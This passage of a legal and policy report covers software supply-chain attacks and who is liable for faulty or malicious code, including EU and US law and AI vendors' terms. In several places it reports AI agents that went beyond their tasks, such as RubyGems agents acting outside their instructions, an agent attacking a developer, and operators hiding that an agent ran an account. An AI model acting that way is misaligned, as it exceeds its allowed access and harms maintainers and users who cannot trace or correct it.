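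| Two human reviewers (Source Level 4) | Lasse Collin's approval of the test files, but not of the extra lines in the archive. Prevention doubtful. | Two people's agreement to the workflow. Prevention doubtful, since Nx already required a review. | Two reviewers for each change. No known harm to prevent. | Nothing useful, since the agents controlled their own packages. |
| Agent record or agent account | Nothing, as far as anyone knows. | Claude's part in the workflow. Tracing only. | An agent, if the operator had agreed to disclose it. Tracing only. | OpenAI, if the agents had used its credentials. Faster tracing, but no prevention. |

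Only two of the cases look realistically preventable, and in both, someone would have had to refuse packages that lacked the right record. The distributions could have required xz's archives to come from a public build workflow. Like building from the repository, this would have made the extra lines publicly visible, but Jia Tan was patient enough to have looked for another way.

If npm had refused the malicious Nx releases because they lacked provenance, the stolen token would have been useless for publishing. The attacker might still have got around this by publishing from inside Nx's publishing workflow, which they had already made run an altered script from their own branch. A package published that way could have had valid provenance, but the provenance would have shown the wrong branch, so users who checked the branch could have rejected the package.

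Nx has since closed some of these gaps, according to Strumpflohner. It no longer uses a long-lived npm token, and a person has to confirm each release with a second authentication step. Nx and its editor extension now check the provenance of the newest version before running it. That check would have protected the developers who were exposed just by opening their editor. TanStack had also given up npm tokens before the attack, but its releases needed no such confirmation, which Linsley lists among the weaknesses to fix.

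Kai Gritun's operator had all the useful information and chose not to give it. Similarly, if the RubyGems agents had used credentials from OpenAI, the registry's team could have identified the company on the first day instead of after four months. But an agent that goes beyond its task may also avoid using the credential meant for it. None of these records would have fixed the flaw in the RubyGems server.

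### Recall and repair

Supporters of provenance can still argue that records of origin make the clean-up faster. The benefits SLSA lists for even its lowest build level include easier debugging, patching and rebuilding, and an inventory of what an organisation's teams use. A team that knows which commit and workflow produced a faulty package can look for others from the same source.

The cases support this. The missing provenance pointed the Nx team to the stolen token. At TanStack, the attestations pointed to the release workflow, and within about two hours of the first malicious release the team had found and deleted the altered cache. Researchers had also published a detailed analysis by then, so the attestations don't fully explain the quick response.

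Agent records could speed up repair in the same way. If they named the model behind each line, developers could search for every change made with a faulty tool, as the kernel developer Kees Cook had wanted to do. For this purpose the records don't need to be forgery-proof, because most developers have no reason to fake them. But they need to be reasonably complete, and the kernel's experience with voluntary labels isn't encouraging.

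Balić writes that provenance is "for forensics, not blame", and that whoever operates the software should answer for the harm it causes. Forensics and blame are harder to separate when the mistake is in a shared library, because the company running the software may have had no part in it. To recover its losses from someone else, the company would first have to show where the code came from.

Faster recall also doesn't help people who have already installed the package. Snyk says automated scans flagged all 84 TanStack versions within six minutes of publication, and an outside researcher reported the attack publicly after about 20 minutes. TanStack couldn't remove most of the versions itself, because npm doesn't let maintainers remove packages that others depend on. It had to wait for npm's security team, which added hours.

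The malware had reached Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, about a minute after the first release. According to Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the company replaced the credentials it thought the malware had taken but missed one, which an attacker used to copy all its repositories. The attacker demanded a ransom, which Grafana Labs refused to pay. The company found no sign that anyone had altered its code or got into customers' production systems. Its engineers froze most code changes for over a week, scanned 1,200 repositories and carried out thousands of extra reviews, and the company hired an outside firm to check the findings. The post-incident review doesn't mention compensation from anyone.

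## European law from December 2026

Neither Grafana Labs nor the developers whose credentials the Nx malware stole are known to have received any compensation. Two European Union laws, both adopted on 23 October 2024, change who has to pay or act after some failures of this kind. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, gives people a right to compensation for harm from defective products and counts software as a product. It covers products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026. The *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires companies to make their connected products secure, under the supervision of public authorities. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027.

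Under both laws, a company that sells a product has the same duties whether a person or an agent wrote the faulty code.

### Liability without fault

A claimant under the directive has to prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. They don't have to prove that anyone was careless, so a manufacturer that tested its product thoroughly may still have to pay.

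A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts look at all the circumstances, including the instructions, the foreseeable uses and any cybersecurity rules that apply. A security hole alone can make a product defective.

The 1985 rules left unclear whether software was a product. The new rules cover software whether it runs on a device or over the internet, and they name AI systems. They exclude "mere source code", which the directive treats as information. The text of a library in a public repository therefore probably isn't a product, although a program running inside a device is.

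The manufacturer of a finished product is liable for defects in the components it builds in. If another commercial manufacturer made the component, the victim can claim the full amount from either company. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. A shop becomes liable if it can't name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request.

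### Who can claim, and for which losses

Only people can claim, not companies, although an insurer that has paid a victim can take over the claim. The kind of loss matters as much as the kind of victim:

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to property used privately, or both privately and for work | Yes |
| Damage to property used only for work | No |
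| The defective product itself | No |
| Destroyed or corrupted data used only privately | Yes |
| Destroyed or corrupted data used for work, even partly | No |
| Leaked data or loss of privacy | No, though data protection law may help |
| Purely financial loss | No |

Most of the harm in the incidents described so far would fall outside this list. The Nx malware mainly stole credentials and exposed private code, and the data that attackers later destroyed belonged to a company. Any Copay customers who lost Bitcoin through event-stream would have had a better argument, because they were private users of a company's app, but a court would have had to decide whether stolen cryptocurrency counts as damaged property.

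Even when the directive covers lost data, the victim gets nothing for material loss if they can restore the data free of charge from a backup. Compensation for distress depends on national law.

### Evidence and defences

Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, including documents the defendant has to compile for the purpose. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The directive's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes.

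If a proven defect typically causes the kind of damage that occurred, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. In technically complex cases where proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court presumes a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it was likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

The disclosure rules apply between claimant and defendant, and the directive leaves evidence held by third parties to national law. Someone who sues only the company that sold a device therefore can't use the directive to get an agent's transcripts from its operator.

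A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. This defence doesn't apply to software still under the manufacturer's control, so a company remains liable if it ships a flawed update or fails to supply a security update needed to keep the product safe.

Another defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available at the time. This defence would hardly cover an ordinary coding mistake that a careful reader could have spotted. The xz backdoor is a harder case because almost nobody would have discovered it. But Freund did, by measuring how long logins took and following up the result, which suggests that it was discoverable.

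An attacker's part in the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim, and no contract can exclude that liability. A court may reduce the compensation if the victim was also at fault, for instance by negligently failing to install an update. Victims have three years to sue from the time they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to sue normally expires ten years after the product reached the market.

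### The exemption for open-source software

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Contributing code doesn't count as putting a product on the market, and publishing it in an open repository generally doesn't either. Charging for the software does count, as does demanding users' personal data, unless the developer uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

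The directive's preamble states that if a company builds an exempt library into something it sells, the company is liable for the library's defects and the library's developers are not. The "as is" clause in the library's licence can't change this, because the victim never agreed to it and the directive would override it even if they had.

While both laws were still proposals, the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE, 2023) objected to using commercial activity to decide which software the rules cover. It argued that much of the software in use would escape the rules while smaller and non-profit projects would suffer. The final directive partly addresses the first objection by making companies liable for the free software inside their products. The second still applies to some extent to a developer who becomes a manufacturer by charging a small amount for a library. A small software business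 can get its commercial customers to agree not to reclaim damages from it, but a victim can still sue it directly.

### Which countries have adopted it

A directive generally creates rights between private parties only once a country has written it into national law. Member states must do this by 9 December 2026, and several seem likely to be late.

Germany has new product liability rules ready for 9 December 2026. They cover apps, other software and AI systems, and allow consumers to claim for lost data (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Another member state may have been first, since the law firm CMS reported the first national adoption around the New Year in its *Transposition Time Updates*. By June, countries including Finland, Czechia, Slovakia and Lithuania had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

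Other countries were further behind. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, a survey from about mid-2026, found no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Austria was still preparing a draft, and France had set up a working group. If a country misses the deadline, victims there would have to rely on the older national law, which courts should interpret in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows.

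National laws will also differ somewhat. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that draft national laws differ on non-material damage, disclosure and the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. The directive lets countries keep rules that deny manufacturers that defence, or introduce new ones for particular types of product.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act adds

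The Cyber Resilience Act is a regulation, so it binds companies without national legislation. It covers commercially supplied hardware and software that connect to a device or network. It does not give victims a separate right to compensation, but a claimant can use a breach of its security rules to help prove a defect under the directive.

From December 2027, manufacturers must exercise "due diligence" over third-party components, including free libraries. Depending on the risk, they might check whether a library gets regular security updates, look for it in public vulnerability databases, or run extra tests. None of these suggested checks involves finding out who wrote the code. Manufacturers must also keep a machine-readable list of components, but it only has to cover the product's top-level dependencies, so it may omit the libraries that those dependencies use.

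A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a library must tell its maintainer and share any fix it has developed. A report with a working patch is much more useful to a volunteer maintainer than a report without one. The manufacturer must also handle vulnerabilities in the whole product for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter.

The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced, and they cover products sold before that date. A manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, fuller details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It must send all three to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and must also inform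 affected users.

Similar deadlines apply to severe incidents, including any that could put malicious code into a product. A manufacturer whose release contained something like the TanStack malware would therefore probably have to report it. The deadlines run from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem, but the EU's reporting platform doesn't record when that happens, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). The manufacturer will therefore need its own records to show whether it reported on time.

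### Foundations, volunteers and attestations

The act places lighter duties on "open-source software stewards". These are organisations, such as some foundations, that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use and play a main role in keeping it going. A steward must have a documented security policy and cooperate with the authorities. It must report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it takes part in development, and it must report severe incidents that affect the systems it provides to developers. Authorities can't fine a steward for breaking the act.

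The European Commission published guidance on these rules on 27 July 2026. It isn't legally binding, but the authorities will probably follow it. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the guidance places responsibility for a free project on whoever publishes it and controls its development and releases. Contributors without that control are not responsible. An individual who offers software for free is outside the act, and a donation link alone doesn't make the project commercial, even if donations exceed its costs. But if users in effect have to donate to get the software, the donation may count as a price.

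Orrick's summary mentions no special rule for AI-written code. Under the ordinary rules, a person whose agent submits a patch would seem to be a contributor like any other.

The guidance did not change the act's dates. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, marks the act as changed, but the consolidated version still has the original publication date of 20 November 2024. This suggests a correction more than a later amendment.

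The Commission may also set up voluntary security attestations for free software. Unlike npm's build attestations, these would assess whether the software meets some or all of the act's requirements. A manufacturer could pay for the assessment of a library it uses, which might bring money to projects that have none. Salve J. Nilsen of the Perl community's security group asked whether a steward could sell attestations and pass some of the income to maintainers. In *CPANSec comments to Draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act*, Nilsen asks what happens once such donations cover a maintainer's expenses, which matters because a volunteer who engages in commercial activity could lose the exemption.

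### A family loses its photographs

Suppose a freelance developer runs an agent that looks for slow code in open-source projects. It finds a volunteer-run library that keeps the contents of two disks identical, and opens a pull request to make it faster. But if one disk is slow to respond, the new code treats it as empty and deletes everything on the other disk to match. The maintainer reads the change quickly and merges it. A foundation hosts the project and pays for its servers.

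A German company uses the new release in a home storage device that it starts selling in 2028. The device deletes a Cologne family's photographs. A recovery firm charges €1,200 and gets half of them back.

The product maker owes the family compensation under the German law implementing the directive. The €1,200 is the clearest part of the claim. The permanently lost photographs probably have little market value, so whether the family gets anything for them depends on the German rules on non-material loss. The directive doesn't cover the device itself, but the family may be able to return it to the shop under ordinary sales law.

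The family has to show that the device held the photographs and deleted them in normal use. That looks like an obvious malfunction in a storage device, which would lead the court to presume a defect. Lost data is a typical result of such a defect. The Cyber Resilience Act requires devices, where applicable, to record changes to data unless the user opts out. If this device lacked a required log, the family would have another reason to ask the court to presume a defect.

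The family doesn't need to know the library's name or that an agent wrote the change. The company could argue that the family was negligent in not keeping another copy. That might reduce the payment, although many people buy such a device to keep their files safe.

The company must also repair the device for its other customers, report the flaw to the library's maintainer and share its fix. It may have to report a severe incident to the authorities too, because the act's definition isn't limited to attacks and covers a product's failure to protect important data. If the company had put the device on the market in 2027, the family would have had the same right to compensation but couldn't have relied on the act's security requirements. Those don't apply to products put on the market before 11 December 2027 unless somebody substantially modifies them later.

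The maintainer owes the family nothing under the directive because the library is free and non-commercial. The act doesn't apply to an individual like this one either. Ordinary national negligence law still applies, but the family would have to prove that the maintainer owed them a duty of care and broke it by merging the change. A court might hesitate to find such a duty towards strangers who bought someone else's product. The company can't use the directive to recover its payment from the maintainer, because the directive allows such claims only against others who are liable under it.

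The foundation is probably a steward. If the authorities ask, it has to show them its security policy and cooperate in reducing the risk. It doesn't have to compensate the family under either law, and it wouldn't be fined even if it had no policy.

The freelance developer who operated the agent only contributed to free software, so neither law makes them pay. To win a negligence claim, the family would have to identify the operator, show that the operator should have checked the agent's work, and link that failure to the lost photographs. Submitting code that nobody had read would be good evidence of carelessness. But if the operator were as anonymous as MJ Rathbun's, the claim would fail because the family couldn't identify them.

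The AI company's position is the least certain. It didn't supply a component of the storage device, which contains code the agent wrote but not the agent itself. But the agent is itself a software product, and the directive protects anyone harmed by a defective product, even if they didn't buy it. The family could argue that an agent is defective if it writes code that deletes files without checking for a slow disk. The directive's preamble gives this argument some support. It says that manufacturers who design a product capable of unexpected behaviour remain liable when that behaviour causes harm.

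The AI company would reply that even good programmers make mistakes, that it told operators to review the code, and that three other parties could have caught the flaw. The last argument is weak because other people's omissions don't reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim. The first is stronger because one bad patch doesn't show that an agent is less safe than people are entitled to expect, though a record of the same mistake in many projects might. The claim would also fail if the company had released the agent as free software outside any commercial activity.

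A family that can sue the product maker has little reason to test any of this. A product maker that has paid thousands of families might test it, because the directive lets the maker seek a contribution from anyone else liable for the same damage. A reliable record of which model wrote the change could then be worth a lot of money.

### The same device in an office

If the device instead belonged to a small architecture company and held its drawings, the company would have no claim under the directive, because only individuals can claim. An architect who worked alone and owned the device personally would have no claim either, because the directive excludes data used for work.

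The architects also can't rely on the directive's presumptions or its ban on contracts that limit liability. They can still sue whoever sold them the device for breach of contract, but the contract may cap damages or exclude liability for lost data, as far as national law allows. Without a contract claim, they usually have to prove negligence. The Cyber Resilience Act still requires the product's maker to repair the flaw, but the repair doesn't compensate the architects for the lost drawings.

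Records of who wrote, checked and approved the change matter much more for the architects than for the family, who could have won without them. To show that the product maker was negligent, the architects would need evidence of what it checked before adopting the new release. To sue the operator, they would need to know that an agent was involved and whether anyone read its work.

### Whether product makers should carry the cost

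The product maker chose the library and earns money from the device. It can test the two together, release a fix and spread the cost of a failure over everyone who buys the device. Victims can also find the maker, whereas they could never find whoever ran the Jia Tan account. The European Union goes further in the directive's preamble, calling liability without fault the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly.

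Manufacturers can object that they cannot realistically inspect every dependency. A modest product may contain hundreds of libraries, each with new releases every few weeks, and agents are increasing the number of changes. Even careful checking might miss a backdoor. In early March 2024, xz would have passed most of the checks that the Cyber Resilience Act suggests, because it had regular updates, a valid signature and no public report of its backdoor.

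This objection works well against blaming manufacturers, but less well against making them pay. Liability without fault exists for cases where nobody could reasonably have prevented the harm, because somebody still has to bear the loss. If the manufacturer doesn't, the family does, and the family had even less chance of finding the flaw. Manufacturers can also reduce the risk without reading everything, by using fewer libraries, waiting a few days before adopting releases that aren't urgent security fixes, and helping pay to maintain the libraries they rely on most.

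Small manufacturers have a more serious complaint, which is that the risk is hard to insure because one flaw in a popular library can break thousands of products on the same day. The directive also doesn't let countries cap the damages. The Commission has to examine the availability of product liability insurance when it reviews the directive, but that review isn't due until December 2030.

The arrangement also puts little pressure on the people who could stop an agent from repeating a mistake. A manufacturer that pays for the deleted photographs will check this library more carefully next time. The operator may never hear about the loss, and the AI company will hear only if somebody traces the code back to its model. The duty to report vulnerabilities to maintainers helps them repair the library, but nobody has a duty to tell the AI company.

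### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second directive in September 2022 to help victims bring claims based on fault. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

Companies as well as individuals could have brought claims under the AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems suspected of causing harm. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's output.

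The proposal would have helped the architects only a little. They would still have had to prove that the operator broke a duty of care and that the faulty code destroyed their drawings. The presumption would have covered the link between the operator's carelessness and the agent's mistake. A coding agent probably wouldn't have counted as high-risk. In that case, the disclosure rule wouldn't have applied, and the architects would have got the presumption only if the court found that link excessively difficult to prove. The proposal's preamble also excluded harm caused by a person acting on an AI system's advice, and the operator could have argued that the maintainer did this by merging the change.

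In October 2026, members of the European Parliament were divided over whether to bring back AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). One Green member compared AI with other consumer products: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The new Product Liability Directive already covers the charger, as well as AI systems that injure people or destroy their private data. New rules would make more difference to businesses and to anyone trying to hold an agent's operator to account.

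## American law, licences and terms of service

An American family whose storage device deleted their photographs would have a weaker claim than the family in Cologne. State law mostly governs liability in the United States, and courts have not settled whether software is a product, for which a manufacturer can be liable even if it took reasonable care. Victims who can't use product liability have to rely on a contract or prove negligence, meaning that somebody's failure to take reasonable care caused the harm. If the bug is in a free library, contract and negligence claims against its developers usually fail.

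### Why users of a free library seldom have a claim

A user can sue for breach of contract only if somebody broke a promise, and normally only if the user gave something in return for it. The maintainers of a free library charge nothing, and the "as is" clause in their licence confirms that they promise nothing. Even companies that sell goods may disclaim the unwritten promises that American commercial law would otherwise add, such as the promise that the goods are fit for ordinary use. *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) reports that courts since the mid-1990s have mostly let software contracts determine who bears a loss, especially if nobody was physically hurt.

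These disclaimers have limits. Some courts have refused to enforce unreasonable terms against consumers, and many states don't let a contract excuse gross negligence, meaning especially serious carelessness. A licence also binds only people who accepted it, and the family never did.

The lack of a contract doesn't rule out a negligence claim either. Courts once let people who had eaten bad food sue only the shop that sold it, but in the early twentieth century they began to allow claims against the manufacturer.

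A bigger obstacle is the economic loss rule, which generally bars negligence claims for purely financial loss. If a faulty library stops a shop's payment system for a day, the shop has lost only money and probably can't recover it. The rule wouldn't apply if the library made a machine overheat and burn the shop down. The rule stops companies from using negligence claims to escape contracts they signed, and limits how many people can sue over one mistake.

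Courts make exceptions when the defendant broke a duty that does not depend on a contract. Choi also cites research showing that some courts have allowed negligence claims for financial loss after data breaches. That could help the developers whose credentials the Nx malware stole, but they would still have to prove that someone was careless.

### Delta's claim against CrowdStrike

Delta Air Lines' dispute with the security company CrowdStrike over paid software shows how hard these rules are to get around. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike released a faulty update to its Falcon software, which crashed more than eight million Windows computers. Delta cancelled 7,000 flights, had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, and sued CrowdStrike in Georgia for losses of more than $500 million.

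On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let part of Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike continue. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* (2025) and Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) give opposite impressions of the ruling, and Reuters says Delta can pursue "much of" its lawsuit. They differ partly because Delta had already withdrawn several claims, including one for product liability. The judge rejected Delta's fraud claim, at least for statements made before the companies signed their contract in June 2022.

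She also rejected Delta's general arguments against the economic loss rule, reasoning that both companies were large and experienced and could have written a contract that avoided it.

Two important claims survived, one for gross negligence and one for computer trespass. AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* quotes the judge's main reason for allowing the gross negligence claim, which was Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. In the trespass claim, Delta says it had opted out of automatic updates, so CrowdStrike had no permission to install this one. People have a duty to stay out of other people's computers with or without a contract, so this claim is a natural exception to the rule. The judge decided only that Delta could try to prove both claims.

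Even if Delta wins, the contract may limit how much it recovers. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects a cap in the single-digit millions of dollars, less than 2% of the loss Delta claims. In its financial report for the quarter to 30 April 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) said that the two sides were still gathering evidence. It also said that it had offered settlements to some other customers, for amounts too small to affect its accounts. The company said its insurance would cover these in full, but few volunteer maintainers have such insurance.

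Delta's passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike, so their position was closer to that of a library's users. They sued CrowdStrike for negligence and public nuisance, and a federal court in Texas dismissed the case in June 2025. *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage* (Bloomberg Tax, 2025) reports that the case was dismissed because federal airline law overrides state claims for expenses such as hotel rooms and new flights. An appeals court upheld the dismissal on 20 May 2026. The passengers then asked all of that court's judges to rehear the case, according to *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit* (Chiem, 2026). Because the dismissal was based on airline law, it offers little guidance on whether people with no contract can sue over a faulty release in other industries.

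### Donated food, blood and code

Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado, argues that people who give code away should be liable when their carelessness causes harm. Most American proposals would hold only the companies that sell finished software responsible. Choi considers this impractical, since those companies can't properly inspect everything they use, and a library's maintainers often know best how their code works and fails.

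Choi uses the history of liability for charities and food donors to answer the usual objection that nobody should sue a volunteer over a gift. Charities were once largely immune from negligence claims. Massachusetts adopted this immunity in 1876 and about 40 states eventually followed, but from the 1940s most of them abandoned it, partly because charities could now buy liability insurance. Lawmakers then worried that businesses would stop giving away food. California passed a law to protect food donors in 1977, and within about ten years every state had one, though none gave donors complete immunity. A federal law of 1996 protects people who donate apparently wholesome food in good faith, but not if they are grossly negligent or cause harm on purpose.

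Donated blood can carry infections such as hepatitis and HIV. A few early courts treated infected blood like bad food and held the supplier liable even if it was not at fault. Nearly all states then passed laws barring such liability, because patients needed transfusions and no test could guarantee safe blood. Those laws still let patients sue a blood bank for negligence.

Choi concludes that donated code should get similar treatment, with some protection for donors but no immunity. He considers two standards of care, both more lenient than ordinary negligence:

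- Under *professional negligence*, a court asks whether the developer followed the accepted practice of the profession. A jury can't substitute its own idea of what would have been reasonable.
- Under *gross negligence*, a developer is liable only for obviously unacceptable conduct.

He finds blood the closer comparison and leans towards the professional standard, because experts disagree about what good software development requires.

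The choice matters for code written by agents. A developer who submits thousands of lines that nobody has read or tested might be grossly negligent, much as Delta says CrowdStrike was. Under the professional standard, the same developer could answer that everybody now works this way. If merging unread code became normal, the standard would drop to match. The blood industry raised a similar problem. There was evidence that it had ignored safeguards it could easily have used, and some courts let juries find that the whole profession's practice was too careless.

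Choi would also impose duties on sites that host code, such as GitHub, which he calls "code banks". These sites might have to check users' identities, scan code for known flaws, warn users about abandoned projects, and require more than one maintainer for projects that become critical. American websites have long had broad immunity for what their users post, but Choi argues that the dangers of bad code could justify an exception. These duties seem more useful than claims against individuals, because GitHub belongs to Microsoft and can afford both the checks and the damages, while many contributors, as Choi acknowledges, have no assets worth suing for.

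Academic researchers would be exempt if they published code to communicate their work. Choi would prefer them to use separate sites, so that other developers don't accidentally build research code into real products. A 1997 federal law already limits the liability of individuals who volunteer for non-profit organisations, though not that of the organisations themselves. A maintainer whose project belongs to a foundation might qualify, but someone who runs a library alone from a personal account probably wouldn't.

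### Would the volunteers leave?

Choi accepts that liability would discourage some contributors and thinks this could be a benefit. In his view, open source has too much poor code and too few skilled maintainers, so a legal risk might keep careless people out and make the rest more professional. He also notes that several prominent developers threatened to abandon their projects over a smaller demand, when the large platforms began to require a second login step. GitHub later reported that nearly 95% of the contributors it had asked in 2023 had complied.

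But a second login step takes a few seconds, while a lawsuit could cost a maintainer their savings. The history of food donation also supports the objection more than Choi allows, because it shows that liability can deter people even if nobody ever sues them. One of his sources found no lawsuit against a food donor up to 2006. Yet fear of liability had kept Wal-Mart from donating, even though it had lawyers who could tell it how small the risk was, and this helped persuade Congress to pass the 1996 law.

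Losing maintainers would matter more than losing food donors, because many open-source projects would have nobody left to repair them. Choi cites an estimate that about 7 million of 11.8 million such projects have only one maintainer. The interviews by Bartsch and colleagues give some reason to expect that maintainers would leave.

The possible damages are also much larger, because a single mistake in a software library could reach millions of people, while a bag of infected blood harms one patient or a few. The author of a small library can't know whether a hospital uses it, whereas someone who donates a tin of soup knows roughly what people will do with it. Any version of Choi's proposal would probably need a cap on damages for individuals, or insurance that somebody else pays for.

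The proposal also would not help most victims of the incidents described so far, because faulty code mostly causes people to lose money, time or secrets. A court could hold a maintainer to Choi's standard, find that they had been careless, and still dismiss the claim under the economic loss rule because the loss was purely financial. The rule does not block claims over bad food or infected blood, because those injure people's bodies.

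### What the AI companies' terms leave to the user

An AI company's agreement with its users also affects who pays for harm. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares 14 policy documents covering nine tools: OpenAI's ChatGPT and API, GitHub Copilot, Claude, Amazon's CodeWhisperer, JetBrains AI Assistant, Cursor, Replit, Sourcegraph Cody and Google's Gemini. The tools came from an earlier survey of 90 coding assistants and from industry lists. Two researchers read the documents separately, sorted the clauses by subject, and discussed unclear cases until they agreed. The main subjects were ownership, responsibility, data use and automated use.

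The study describes its findings as preliminary. For CodeWhisperer it had only a service-level agreement from 2023, and for Claude it used the consumer terms, although a business would normally sign different ones. The links date from 12 February 2026, and companies change their terms often. The table shows the clauses that matter most here:

| Tool | What the user gets | What the user takes on |
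|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ownership of the output | A duty to check that it is accurate and suitable, with human review where appropriate |
| Claude | Anthropic's rights in the output | All the risk of using it |
| GitHub Copilot | Not reported | Full responsibility for suggestions, including whether they break the law or infringe others' rights |
| Sourcegraph Cody | Ownership of inputs and outputs | The risk left by the general limits on Sourcegraph's liability |
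| JetBrains AI Assistant | Ownership of inputs | Sole responsibility for submissions, and the cost of claims against JetBrains over inputs or outputs |
| Cursor | Not reported | The cost of claims over unauthorised use, broken laws, infringed rights or submitted content |
| Replit | Not reported | Any loss Replit suffers because of the user's activity |

The terms therefore give the user both ownership and responsibility. This is reasonable when a developer accepts one suggested line at a time, since they can read the line and nobody else knows what it is for. It makes less sense when an agent works alone for hours. Treude argues that the terms treat everything an agent does as if the user had meant it. Anthropic's terms come closest to addressing agents directly, because they also cover "actions" such as manipulating software, but the user bears the risk of those actions too.

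Treude would prefer to divide responsibility by stage, with separate records of who started a task, who approved the plan, who carried it out and who merged the result. Such records would have filled the gaps in the public accounts of the Nx workflow.

The study found little about disclosure. OpenAI forbids users to claim that a person produced its models' output. An operator who passed an agent off as human might break that rule, but a deceived maintainer isn't a party to the agreement, so normally only OpenAI could enforce it. Not mentioning that the account is run by an agent, as Kai Gritun's operator did on GitHub, might not break the rule.

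### An indemnity, and a cap of $100

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone's costs if a third party sues them. OpenAI's service terms of 9 January 2026 indemnify business customers against claims about output. The indemnity is aimed at copyright and similar claims, so it would help a company whose agent copied someone else's code, but not one whose agent wrote a security hole. CrowdStrike says its own customer indemnities also generally cover copyright and similar claims.

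OpenAI doesn't have to indemnify a customer who turned off or ignored relevant safety, filtering or citation features, and it offers no indemnity for test versions of its services. A company that wanted this protection would need records showing which features were on when the agent wrote the code.

Anthropic's consumer terms of 8 October 2025 limit its total liability to $100 or what the user paid, whichever is greater. For a developer on an ordinary subscription, that is less than an expert would charge for an afternoon's work after an attack.

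These limits apply between the company and its customer. Someone harmed by a faulty library never agreed to them and could, in principle, sue the AI company for more. They would have to show that the company owed them a duty of care or had sold a defective product, and overcome the economic loss rule. If they sued the maker of Cursor or Replit, that company might use its indemnity clause to recover its costs from the developer who had used the tool.

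### When an agent goes beyond its instructions

An employer usually has to pay for harm that an employee carelessly causes in the course of their work, even if the employee disobeyed an instruction. Courts have no equivalent rule for an AI agent, which isn't a person in law and can't be negligent. The victim therefore has to show that a person or company was careless, for instance by giving the agent too much access, failing to watch it, or submitting its code without reading it.

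The operator's best argument is often that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. That argument has become less convincing since the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute all published accounts of agents that went beyond their tasks. An operator who now leaves an agent unsupervised on a long task with an open internet connection has been warned of this risk. The operator could also blame the maintainer who merged the code. In most states, the maintainer's fault would reduce the operator's share of the damages but not necessarily end the claim.

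Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun, who said they had not told it to attack Scott Shambaugh, could not have relied on that alone in a Californian court.

AB 316 doesn't make anyone liable by itself. The victim still has to prove negligence or some other wrong, and the defendant can still dispute what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and how much of the fault was somebody else's. In practice, defendants may replace "the agent did it by itself" with "I could not have known that the agent would do it". The second argument is better, because the operator at least has to explain what they knew and what precautions they took. It is also unclear whether a maintainer who merges an agent's patch has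 "used" AI in the law's sense.

Some proposals in Congress would expand AI developers' liability, and others would limit it. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would let victims bring product liability claims against AI developers in federal court, and would stop developers from using contracts to limit their liability unreasonably. As introduced, the bill also counts financial injury as harm, so it could help people whose claims the economic loss rule now bars. It went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and will lapse unless Congress passes it by 3 January 2027, when the current term ends.

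The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would instead protect AI developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, provided the developers publish details about their models. Most programmers need no licence to work, so they probably would not count as professionals under the bill. It faces the same deadline.

### Breaking in without meaning to

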